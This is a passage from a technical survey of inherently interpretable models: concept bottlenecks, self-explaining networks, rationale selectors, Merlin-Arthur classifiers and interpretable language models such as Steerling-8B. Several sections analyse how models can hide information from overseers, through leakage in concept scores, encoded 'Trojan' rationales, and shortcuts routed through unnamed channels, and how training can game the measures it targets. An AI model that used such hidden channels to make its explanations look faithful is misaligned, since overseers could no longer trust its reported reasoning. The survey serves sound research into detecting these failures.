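| Minimal, low *γ* | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Minimal, medium *γ* | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Minimal, high *γ* | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |
| Thresholded concepts | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% |

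On the robot-arm task, the ordinary bottleneck was almost always right, although the listed concepts seem to support an accuracy of only about 25%. Most of its success must have come from other information contained in the concept scores. The scores even contained some information about the arm's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

The penalty did much less on photographs, where its strongest version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is still difficult for varied images. The results from correcting concepts were more encouraging. Minimal models with low or medium *γ* generally gained the most from corrections, whereas correcting many concepts could increase the error of an ordinary bottleneck.

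### Hard concepts

A simpler remedy is to round every score to "yes" or "no" before *f* receives it. The "has wings" score then passes on at most one bit, and the sparrow, robin and eagle become indistinguishable. (The thresholded model in the table still shows 28.2% leakage because the test reads the scores before rounding. The extra information is still inside the network, but *f* can't use it.)

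Hard concepts also make leakage easier to detect. If every rounded prediction matches the true concept, the predictions carry no information beyond the concepts themselves. A network could still encode "eagle" by predicting that eagles have no wings, but that prediction would be visibly wrong. Continuous scores can leak a great deal of information even when they all round to the correct answers.

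Preventing leakage reduces accuracy, as the table shows, and the loss is large when the concept list leaves out something important. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, try to avoid this loss by replacing the list with free text. An already trained captioning model describes each image in several captions, a program removes the class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from what remains. They call this free of leakage by construction. The classifier never receives the pixels, and training it cannot alter the captions. But the captioning model might recognise a robin and describe what robins usually look like, or favour certain phrases for certain species. The design therefore guarantees that the classifier receives information about the image only through the captions, but not that the captions describe the image accurately.

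### Training on a leakage score

If leakage can be measured, a developer can also train a model to reduce the measurement. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this in a model for text and images called f-CBM. They start from a published measure, concept-task leakage:

CTL = max(0, (*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)) / *H*(*y*))

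*I* is mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label. For the "has wings" score, the measure is (2 − 0.81)/2, or about 0.59. To use the measure as a loss, Moreau and colleagues estimate the information with smooth curves, so that training can follow its slope. They also square the difference, which penalises a score that carries too little information as well as one that carries too much.

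In tests on news articles with photographs, adding this loss cut average leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts, which the loss didn't target, also fell. That is only mildly reassuring, because the two kinds of leakage were already strongly correlated and so are not very independent checks.

Correcting the concept scores by hand is a better held-out measure. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, replacing them with the true values should improve accuracy. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only one of four methods whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers corrected more concepts. An independently trained bottleneck improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. A third method got worse, and the fourth, a "label-free" bottleneck whose concept labels came from other models, barely changed. In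 this case, the measure used in training and the held-out measure improved together.

The correction test covered only one dataset and one model size. f-CBM also has a more flexible final layer than its competitors, which by itself halved the concept error in a separate test, so the improvement can't all be credited to the penalty. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and other models, not people, supplied the "true" values by scoring how well each concept matched the text and image, so the test measures agreement with those models. On birds, with the larger of two underlying networks, f-CBM did worse than independent training. Its leakage was 0.045, against 0.025, and its concept error was more than three times as high.

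The leakage score also does not detect every error, because it compares only the amount of information and not its content. Suppose the "has wings" score were high for eagles and low for the other three animals. It would carry 0.81 bits about the species, as much as the true concept does, so its measured leakage would be zero. The concept loss would normally prevent this, which is a good reason to keep both losses.

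A model can get a good leakage score by ignoring its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concept-task leakage of 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.0017 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so no information needed to leak through them.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test less prone to this problem. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so if the model still predicts well, information must be reaching its predictions some other way. A label-free bottleneck leaked strongly on this test.

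### Bottlenecks fitted to a finished model

Many developers add a bottleneck to an already trained network because concept labels are expensive. They freeze the network, learn a projection from its activations to concept scores, and train a new classifier on the scores. The labels for the projection come from another dataset or from a model that matches images with words.

High accuracy is little evidence that such a bottleneck uses meaningful concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85% accuracy on a 100-class image task using random strings of letters as the concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. This can happen when the concept scores are *Wa*, where *a* is the list of activations, and the classifier multiplies them by *V*. The result, *VWa*, is a single linear classifier applied to the original activations. Tapli and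 colleagues add a non-linear step before the scores so that the two multiplications no longer combine into one. This removes one way around the concepts, but continuous scores can still carry extra information.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that random projections also work well if there are enough of them. With two activations, for example, the meaningless "concepts" *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *a*₁ − *a*₂ are enough to recover both. A classifier can undo the projection and use the original activations as if there were no bottleneck.

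They also found a problem that would remain even if nothing leaked. They call a projection faithful when its scores match the true concepts on the images the model will handle. Any explanation that uses the concepts' names depends on this. They tested it on synthetic images of shapes with known colours and textures. In each case they compared the learned classifier with an ideal one that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

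| Source of concept labels | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different patterns | 100% | 21% |
| An object detector, Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |

Guessing would give about 3%. The correct rule is fixed in advance, so it can't use information hidden in the scores, and nothing leaks through it. It fails because the scores are wrong. A "striped" score learned from abstract patterns may not indicate whether small shapes have stripes, and the learned classifier masks this failure by adapting to whatever the scores contain.

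The last row shows that wrong labels needn't do much harm if the errors are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for standard linear projections, the errors cancel out if they are uncorrelated with the network's activations. A labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects water makes correlated errors, which the projection learns. In their tests, the errors of all three labelling models were correlated with the activations.

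### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" isn't on the list, a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles, and few people will use a model that performs badly.

The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for gaps in the concept list and the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the errors the model makes when all its concepts are set to their true values.

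The main experiment cuts the bird data to 22 concepts. A strictly independent bottleneck was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, with 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concepts, was right 73.3% of the time. It predicted the concepts about as well and gained more from corrections. On average, 4.31 of the five activations with the largest weights for each species were the same in the hybrid and strict models, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starts.

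*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, weakens part of this case. It proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even if one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other holds as closely as you like. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions alone couldn't guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on how *f* uses the scores.

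They also found that training on fully corrected concepts doesn't reliably make partial corrections safe. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two concepts whose true values are 1 and 0, but the model predicts 0 and 1. Its answer, 1, is right by luck. Correcting both concepts leaves the answer right, but correcting only the first changes it to 2. A loss computed only after every concept is corrected doesn't penalize this error, and users with hundreds of concepts to check will rarely correct them all. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, because training improved the measure it targeted without reliably improving what users needed. Verghese and colleagues added a loss that penalizes any correction along the way that makes the prediction worse, which substantially reduced the harm.

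The defence is convincing about accuracy but less so about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But a strict bottleneck with too few concepts still gives a complete account of how its label follows from its concepts, even when the label is wrong. In the hybrid, 26 percentage points of accuracy depend on unnamed activations, which an explanation in terms of the 22 concepts leaves out. The similar top-five weights don't resolve this problem, because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones.

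Leakage might also let a model rely on a shortcut, such as the snow behind a husky. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but sets it aside as a problem for neural networks in general. Where the shortcut is matters a good deal to an overseer. It has to pass through a named concept in a strict bottleneck, so someone might notice that the concept is wrong, whereas in a hybrid it can pass through the unnamed activations while every concept score is correct.

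When people must be able to say what a decision was based on, a strict bottleneck with hard, independently trained concepts seems to justify a considerable loss of accuracy, and a large loss is a useful sign that the list needs more concepts. When accuracy comes first, a separate channel that is openly left unnamed is still better than species information hidden in the decimals of "has wings", because a developer can blank out the channel and report how many predictions change. However, Koh and colleagues warned that such side channels may also carry information about the named concepts, which would prevent a user from cleanly correcting one of them.

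## Models that produce their own explanation: self-explaining networks and rationale models

People must choose and label the concepts in a concept bottleneck, and the concept scores alone don't show how much each concept mattered in a particular case. Some models produce more of the explanation themselves, either as a small weighted sum for each input or as a selection of words that the prediction is based on.

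Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which is easy to read because each input has a fixed coefficient and the output is a sum. Their self-explaining neural network keeps the sum but lets the coefficients change from one input to the next:

*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + … + *θ*ₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

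One network turns the input *x* into a few concept values *h*, and another, usually larger, computes the coefficients *θ* from the same input. The explanation is the list of values and coefficients. Suppose the model is scoring a handwritten digit as a possible 7:

| Concept | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Top bar | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
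| Closed loop | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The score is 2.7, and the table accounts for all of it. But if the value for the top bar rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the score wouldn't necessarily rise by 0.15, as a reader of the table would expect, because the coefficients come from a network that reads the same image. The change to the bar might also cut the coefficient for the diagonal stroke from 2.0 to 1.5, and the score would then fall to 1.35 + 1.35 − 0.3 = 2.4.

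To discourage this, training adds a penalty:

‖∇*f*(*x*) − Σ *θ*ᵢ(*x*)∇*h*ᵢ(*x*)‖

Here ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the input. The sum is how fast the output would change if the coefficients stayed fixed, and ∇*f* is how fast it actually changes. The penalty is therefore zero when the coefficients correctly predict the effect of very small changes to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without such a constraint their model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network.

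An ordinary black box can satisfy this constraint at almost every input. Many networks consist of layers that multiply and add, then set negative results to zero. If such a network adds no constants, its output is exactly the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the output's slope with respect to that input. With raw pixels as the concepts and these slopes as the coefficients, the network fits the formula, and its penalty is zero at almost every input. The coefficients can still jump when a tiny change to the image switches a unit on or off, but training computes the penalty only at individual inputs, which almost never fall exactly where a jump occurs.

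Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested stability by searching, for each input, for a nearby one whose explanation differed as much as possible relative to the difference in concept values. Their model's explanations were much more stable than those of LIME and the other post-hoc methods they compared. The search was more limited for the post-hoc methods, so the comparison if anything favoured them. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. On data about COMPAS risk scores, it was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

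An explanation can be stable without being faithful, since one that never changed would be perfectly stable. To test faithfulness, the researchers set one coefficient at a time to zero and checked whether the predicted probability fell most for the concepts that the explanation ranked highest. In a sum, this removes exactly that concept's contribution, so a good result follows largely from the arithmetic and is little evidence about the two networks that supply the numbers.

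### Opaque concepts

If nobody supplies the concepts, the model has to learn them. Training encourages it to keep enough information to reconstruct the input and to use few concepts at a time. People then interpret each concept by looking at the training images that give it the highest values. On digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a concept that seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s, but it might equally have been responding to anything that looked like a 7.

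In the worst case, the concept network contains an entire ordinary classifier. For example, *h*₁ could be the finished score for 7, with *θ*₁ fixed at 1 and the other coefficients at 0. The sum would give the right score, and the penalty would be zero because the coefficients never change. The other concepts could hold whatever the model needs to reconstruct the image. The explanation would then be that concept 1 was high, which is true but useless. Hiding the classifier in the coefficients is harder, because if *h*₁ were always 1 and *θ*₁ computed the score, the penalty would equal the full slope of the output.

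Other researchers have raised both possibilities. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, warn that a network trained to output the coefficients of a linear model can encode the answer in those coefficients. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2021), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, worry that learned concepts can turn into a reshuffled list of class scores, so they add a loss that rewards variety in the concepts that are active.

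Parekh and colleagues also stop computing the prediction from the explanation. An unrestricted network makes the prediction, and a second network is trained alongside it to reproduce its output from a few concepts computed from the first network's activations. They separately analyze cases where the two networks disagree. Leaving the first network unrestricted protects accuracy, but the explanation again comes from an imitation of that network, even though the imitation has access to its activations.

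Concepts chosen by experts would at least define what each *h* is supposed to mean, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer them where they exist. But a model that learns to predict such concepts can still leak extra information through its predictions, as a concept bottleneck can.

### Selecting words

Rationale models don't need invented concepts, because they explain a prediction with words from the input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained two networks together. A selector marks each word of a text as kept or dropped, and a predictor receives only the kept words. Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. Both networks learn by reducing

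(prediction − true rating)² + *λ*₁ × (words kept) + *λ*₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The first term favors rationales that are enough to predict the rating, the second favors short ones, and the third favors phrases over scattered words.

They tested this on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. Of the words the selector kept for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, and the figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. An attention model that picked about as many words scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These numbers show that the selector found the right topic, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

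Training the word selector and the predictor together is difficult because each word is either kept or dropped, which leaves no gradient to follow through the selection step. Lei and colleagues estimated the gradient by sampling a few selections for each text, which can make results erratic. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, split the process into stages. They train a first model on the full texts and score each word by that model's attention or gradients. They then keep the highest-scoring words or passage and train a new predictor on these extracts alone. The scores don't have to explain the first model faithfully, because the new predictor receives only the extracts.

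The table gives the best version of each method on five datasets. The F1 score balances false alarms against misses, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Text kept | F1, full text | F1, joint training | F1, separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
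| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training comes close to the full-text model on three of the five tasks and within 0.05 on a fourth. Jain and colleagues also asked people to guess the label from the extracts. On film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with extracts from the separately trained method and 88% with extracts from joint training. They were right 84% of the time with random extracts of the same length, so a random third of a film review is usually enough to guess the label. On questions about a passage, people were right 69% of the time with extracts from the separately trained method and 65% with random ones.

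Jain and colleagues call their method faithful by construction, and it does establish which words the predictor received. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the selector chose those words or how the predictor used them.

### Rationales that encode the answer

The missing "why" leaves room for codes like the comma that stood for a favourable film review. Ordinary words can serve just as well, as in these two restaurant reviews, one negative and one positive:

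- The soup was cold and the waiter was rude that evening
- The soup was wonderful and we will return some other evening

A selector trained jointly with a predictor can learn to keep only the first word of a negative review and only the last word of a positive one. The predictor receives "The" from the start of the text or "evening" from the end, and infers the label from the word's position. Both reviews contain both words, so neither word is evidence of sentiment. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) uses this example to show that a rationale can be short and sufficient for the prediction without being a valid explanation.

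The predictor still depends only on the rationale, but the selector used "cold" and "rude" to choose that rationale. If someone changed them to "hot" and "kind", the selector would keep the other word and the prediction would flip. Unselected words are therefore guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction only when the selection is fixed. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common claim of a guarantee without this condition.

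Training can even favor the code. In the loss used by Lei and colleagues, keeping "cold" and "rude" adds a penalty of 2*λ*₁ + 4*λ*₂, because each isolated word in the middle of a text adds two switches. Keeping one word at the edge adds a penalty of *λ*₁ plus at most 2*λ*₂. Both selections allow a perfect prediction, so the uninformative one has the lower total loss.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes, and each selected feature adds to the loss, then joint training selects at most one feature at the optimum. On images of handwritten digits, an existing joint method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel out of 784. A separately trained model, meant to detect such codes, scored 11.4% on the same pixels, which is close to chance.

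They also describe a less obvious omission, in which the selector leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the appropriate scan, and the predictor can then infer the result from the type of scan. In synthetic data with a feature of this kind, three joint methods selected that feature between 24% and 62% of the time, although it mattered in every case.

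*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls such encoded rationales Trojan explanations and notes that the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't exclude them. Whether they are faithful depends on what counts as the model. They are faithful to the predictor, but they omit the step in which the selector, which is also part of the system, made the decision.

Accuracy does not reveal this problem. Liu and colleagues list a standard joint model that judged service in hotel reviews correctly 97.5% of the time, although its rationales had an F1 score of only 33.5 out of 100 for overlap with the words annotators had marked. They also show a beer review for which the entire rationale was a full stop, though they say they picked this example for effect. The early results may have looked good partly because Lei and colleagues predicted fine-grained ratings. *Rethinking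 Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that codes are less likely to arise with such ratings than in yes-or-no tasks.

### Separate training and added losses

The staged method of Jain and colleagues doesn't reward the first model for sending a code, but the final predictor can still learn one. The predictor trains on the selected extracts, so if the first model happens to attend to different kinds of words in positive and negative texts, the predictor can learn from that pattern.

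Jethani and colleagues also remove the selector's opportunity to encode the prediction in its choice of features. Their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, and the selector then has to find features that are informative to this predictor. A code wouldn't help the selector, because the predictor never learned it. On digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and the separate model that had scored 11.4% on the pixels chosen by L2X scored 86.7% on those chosen by REAL-X.

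That second figure is not fully independent, because the separate model is trained in the same way as REAL-X's own predictor. Two radiologists provided a better held-out measure by ranking the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, without knowing which method had made each selection. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

The method assumes that the predictor gives the right probabilities for every possible selection of pixels. But random selection keeps each pixel with a probability of one half, so the predictor trains on about 392 pixels at a time and practically never on fewer than 300. A short rationale has far fewer pixels than these training inputs.

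Another remedy, from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, keeps joint training but adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The loss penalises the selector when this network does nearly as well as the main predictor. The first-word, last-word code is penalised because it leaves "cold" and "rude" unselected, and the third network can predict the label from them. The paper proves that a rationale meeting all its conditions minimises the total loss, provided that such a rationale exists and the predictors are powerful enough.

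In practice, the added loss only partly solved the problem. On beer reviews, when the selector had been told the likely label, the third network could predict the rating from the leftover words 85.8% of the time. The added loss reduced this to 73.6%, still well above the 51.3% it scored when no words were left. The conditions also allow the selector to pass the predictor a code along with the informative words. For example, it could keep every informative word and add a full stop whenever the review is positive, and the predictor could then look only for the full stop.

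To stop the predictor from relying on such a code, Liu and colleagues train an attacker to pick words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50/50 answer on whatever the attacker selects. Genuine evidence can still influence the predictor, as long as positive phrases occur at least as often in positive texts as in negative ones. The predictor's confidence that such a phrase is positive should then settle at 75% or more.

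Training directly targeted the attack's success rate, which fell to about 50%, close to chance. Overlap with the words annotators marked also improved, although it was not used in training. For a standard joint model, overlap rose in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by up to 9 points, and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service. The best result, 82.7 for beer appearance, came from combining the attack with an earlier remedy in which the selector and predictor share part of their network. All the text experiments used one random seed, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

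The combined method scored 57.7 for appearance with small recurrent networks and a tenth of the text kept, but only 33.6 with the larger BERT. A stronger predictor can probably exploit subtler patterns, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

### Sufficient reasons

"Sufficient" has so far meant that a predictor trained on rationales does well on average. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) uses a stricter definition that applies to each prediction. A set of input features is a sufficient reason if the model's answer stays the same when those features keep their values and the others change.

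Whether a set of features counts as a sufficient reason for a decision depends on how the test changes the other features. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and no debts, or has a guarantor. For an applicant with a steady income, no debts and no guarantor, the first two facts are a sufficient reason, because the bank would approve the loan with or without a guarantor. A test that takes less computation replaces every feature outside the set with a default value. If the defaults happen to describe someone with a guarantor, even an empty set passes as an explanation, because the bank would approve the default applicant.

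A sufficient reason is a set of input features that is enough to determine a model's prediction. Bassan and colleagues distinguish tests of sufficiency that replace the remaining features with a fixed default, random values, or every possible value within some range of the original. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network is NP-complete with a fixed default, so no efficient general method is likely to exist, and that it is even harder with the other two. Even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is intractable in general.

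One approach trains the network to output a reason with each prediction: a small set of input features that should be enough to give the same answer. During training, the network runs once on the whole input and again with the unselected features replaced. One loss penalises a changed answer and another penalises a long reason. In reported experiments, the reasons were short and faithful, producing them took much less computation than post-hoc search, and accuracy stayed about the same.

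Training encourages the network to give sufficient reasons but doesn't prove that its reason for a new input is sufficient. With a fixed default, a user can check any particular reason by running the network once more, which few other explanations allow. Checking every value in a range is computationally hard, even for one reason. A sufficient reason can still be a code for the answer, because the network learns to choose features and to answer from them at the same time. The first-word, last-word trick would therefore pass the check with a fixed default.

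### Rationales with a formal bound

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, where a verifier must reach the right answer with help from a prover it can't trust. A selector called Merlin picks part of an input to show its true class. A second selector, Morgana, picks part of the same input to suggest the wrong class. The classifier, Arthur, receives one selection without being told which selector it came from, and may answer "don't know".

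Sea and sky might be equally common in photographs of boats and photographs of islands. Merlin could still show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. But Morgana could then show the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show something that only one class contains, such as a hull.

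The resulting theorem assumes that Arthur and Morgana both play as well as possible. If *ε* is the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur or Morgana gets the wrong one, then Merlin's selections completely determine the class on some subset containing at least 1 − *ε* of the data. The theorem applies only when there are two classes and every input clearly belongs to one of them.

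A small *ε* does not guarantee that Merlin's selections are nearly always informative on the full data, as an example in the paper shows. One class contains six pictures of a single fish, each a different kind, and one picture of six different fruits. The other contains six pictures of a single fruit, each a different kind, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, so *ε* is 2/14, or 1/7. Each kind of fish and fruit appears exactly once in each class, so any particular selection, such as a trout, carries no information about the class.

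Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation. It is 6 in the example, and they find it difficult to calculate for complex data. It can't exceed the number of possible selections in a single input, but that number can be enormous for an image. Another theorem includes the correlation explicitly and doesn't require any of the three networks to play perfectly. It relies instead on how strong Morgana is relative to Merlin. A developer can measure on test data how often Merlin succeeds and Morgana fails, but Morgana may rarely succeed only because it is weak.

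*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same game to encoded concepts and has the same problem with correlated features. In both versions, the bound concerns how much the selected features reveal about the class. Every guarantee would still hold if Merlin recognised a boat by its wake but showed Arthur the hull.

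## Language models designed to be interpretable

Most of the models described so far choose between a few classes. A language model has to continue text on any subject, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) from about 100,000 options. Nobody could write down all the concepts it might need. Some developers therefore add an unnamed channel for whatever the named concepts miss, and some have language models write a very long list of concepts. Others name no concepts in advance and simplify the connections within the network.

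### Concept bottleneck language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a text classifier and a text generator. For the classifier, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, for example 208 in total for the sentiment of film reviews. Another model scores how similar each training text is to each concept, and the network learns to reproduce those scores. A linear layer then predicts the class. A concept with activation *a* and weight *w* contributes *wa* to the class's score. Because of the architecture, these contributions plus a constant add up to the score exactly for every text.

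The cost in accuracy was small once the researchers had corrected the concept scores used in training:

| Task | Ordinary model | Bottleneck | Bottleneck, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.62% | 90.12% | 94.07% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 97.78% | 93.12% | 98.06% |
| Topic of news articles | 95.08% | 90.09% | 94.53% |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 99.17% | 98.31% | 99.28% |

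But the correction also undermines the explanation, because it sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT listed that concept under a class other than the text's true class. For example, if "excellent acting" is listed under positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a zero for that concept. To reproduce such scores, the network has to infer the class before it can score the concept. The training labels therefore leak class information into the concept activations, and the activation for "excellent acting" comes to mean something like "positive review that mentions good acting".

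Sun and colleagues' faithfulness tests wouldn't reveal the problem. In one, people judged whether the texts that most activated a concept matched its name. A positive review praising the acting would match. In the other, people chose the better of two models' explanations, which measures plausibility.

The named concepts don't provide all the information the generator needs, so the layer that predicts the next token also receives a side channel of unnamed activations. The architecture doesn't stop this side channel from duplicating the named concepts, the problem Koh and colleagues warned of, so the researchers added adversarial training. A classifier learns to recover the concepts from the side channel, while the side channel learns to make the classifier fail. Even if this classifier fails, a stronger one might still recover the concepts.

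Sun and colleagues report that the generator also matches the performance of standard models. This is weaker evidence than the classifier's results, because a generator with a good enough side channel could produce fluent text while making little use of the named concepts.

### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt, Steerling-8B, by the company Guide Labs. (Madsen was also the first author of the 2024 paper that criticized both designed and post-hoc explanations.) Guide Labs trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of writing strictly from left to right.

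At each position, a transformer with 32 layers produces a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass *h* straight to the final layer, which scores every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is a sum of vectors for named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1, and *u* is a similar sum for unnamed concepts. The model has 33,732 named and 101,196 unnamed concepts, but at any position it uses only the 32 named and 128 unnamed ones with the highest activations. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the concepts fail to capture. The final layer is linear, so if its weights for token *y* are *W*ᵧ, then

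score of *y* = *k* · *W*ᵧ + *u* · *W*ᵧ + *ε* · *W*ᵧ

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. With invented numbers, the score for "goalkeeper" might be made up like this:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Association football" | 2.1 |
| "Sports journalism" | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | 3.4 |
| Remainder | 0.9 |
| Total | 7.0 |

The three parts add up exactly to *h* only because the researchers define *ε* as *h* − *k* − *u*, so they would do so even if the concept vectors and activations were random. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck forces the prediction to depend only on the concept scores, whereas in Steerling all of *h* still reaches the final layer. Steerling's architecture therefore guarantees the sum, but whether the concept names are right and *ε* is small depends on training.

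Without the remainder, Steerling would have a real bottleneck, though most of its concepts would still be unnamed. The researchers tested a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and no remainder. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder, so they kept it.

### Named and unnamed contributions

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a prediction that goes through the concepts by adding the sizes of the named and unnamed terms and dividing by the total size of all three terms. In the "goalkeeper" example, this share is (2.7 + 3.4)/7.0, or 0.87. Steerling's average share was 0.851 after its main training, 0.876 after a second stage with more mathematics and code, and 0.893 after training to follow instructions.

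The measure pools named and unnamed concepts, so a score of 89% doesn't mean that people can understand 89% of a prediction. The score would still be 0.87 if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 6.0. One of the training losses also trains the unnamed part to copy whatever the labelled concepts leave out of *h*, and a better copy raises the score without giving a reader any more information. Removing the remainder raises the score to 1.0, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge doesn't indicate a better decomposition.

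Another loss is meant to reduce overlap between the named and unnamed parts, like Sun and colleagues' adversary, but it penalises only linear correlation. Measured overlap fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage of training, then rose to 2.863 during instruction training, while the share going through concepts also rose.

### Where the concept labels come from

Language models produced nearly all the labels. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, tagged 44 million short passages with 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped these tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates left the final list. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus. When Mistral Small graded that model's labels on new passages, they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means "weakly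 present" and 3 means "moderately present".

People checked a sample of the names. They read lists of words typical of the passages with a given label, and in 55% of responses they said the words formed a recognizable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the model's names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people at 3.50. The names therefore seem to suit the groups of passages, at least where the groups make sense, but these results don't show that Steerling's activations follow the names.

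The concept loss is supposed to check that. It is the average cross-entropy between labels and activations over all the named concepts, and Steerling's is 0.002. This low value is weak evidence because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002.

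A more informative measure is how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most match the concept's name, as graded by Mistral Small. The average grade was 3.73 out of 5 after the main training and 3.81 at the end. The measure was held out during the main training, where no loss directly rewarded it. In the second stage, the researchers added a loss that rewards the model for producing a concept's typical words when they inject its vector, which is close to what the measure tests.

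Models with the same architecture can score differently on this measure depending on how they are trained. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones before the final layer, to limit leakage. In small test models, phasing this out completely during the main training preserved the exact sum and left general ability unchanged, but the grade stalled at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7.

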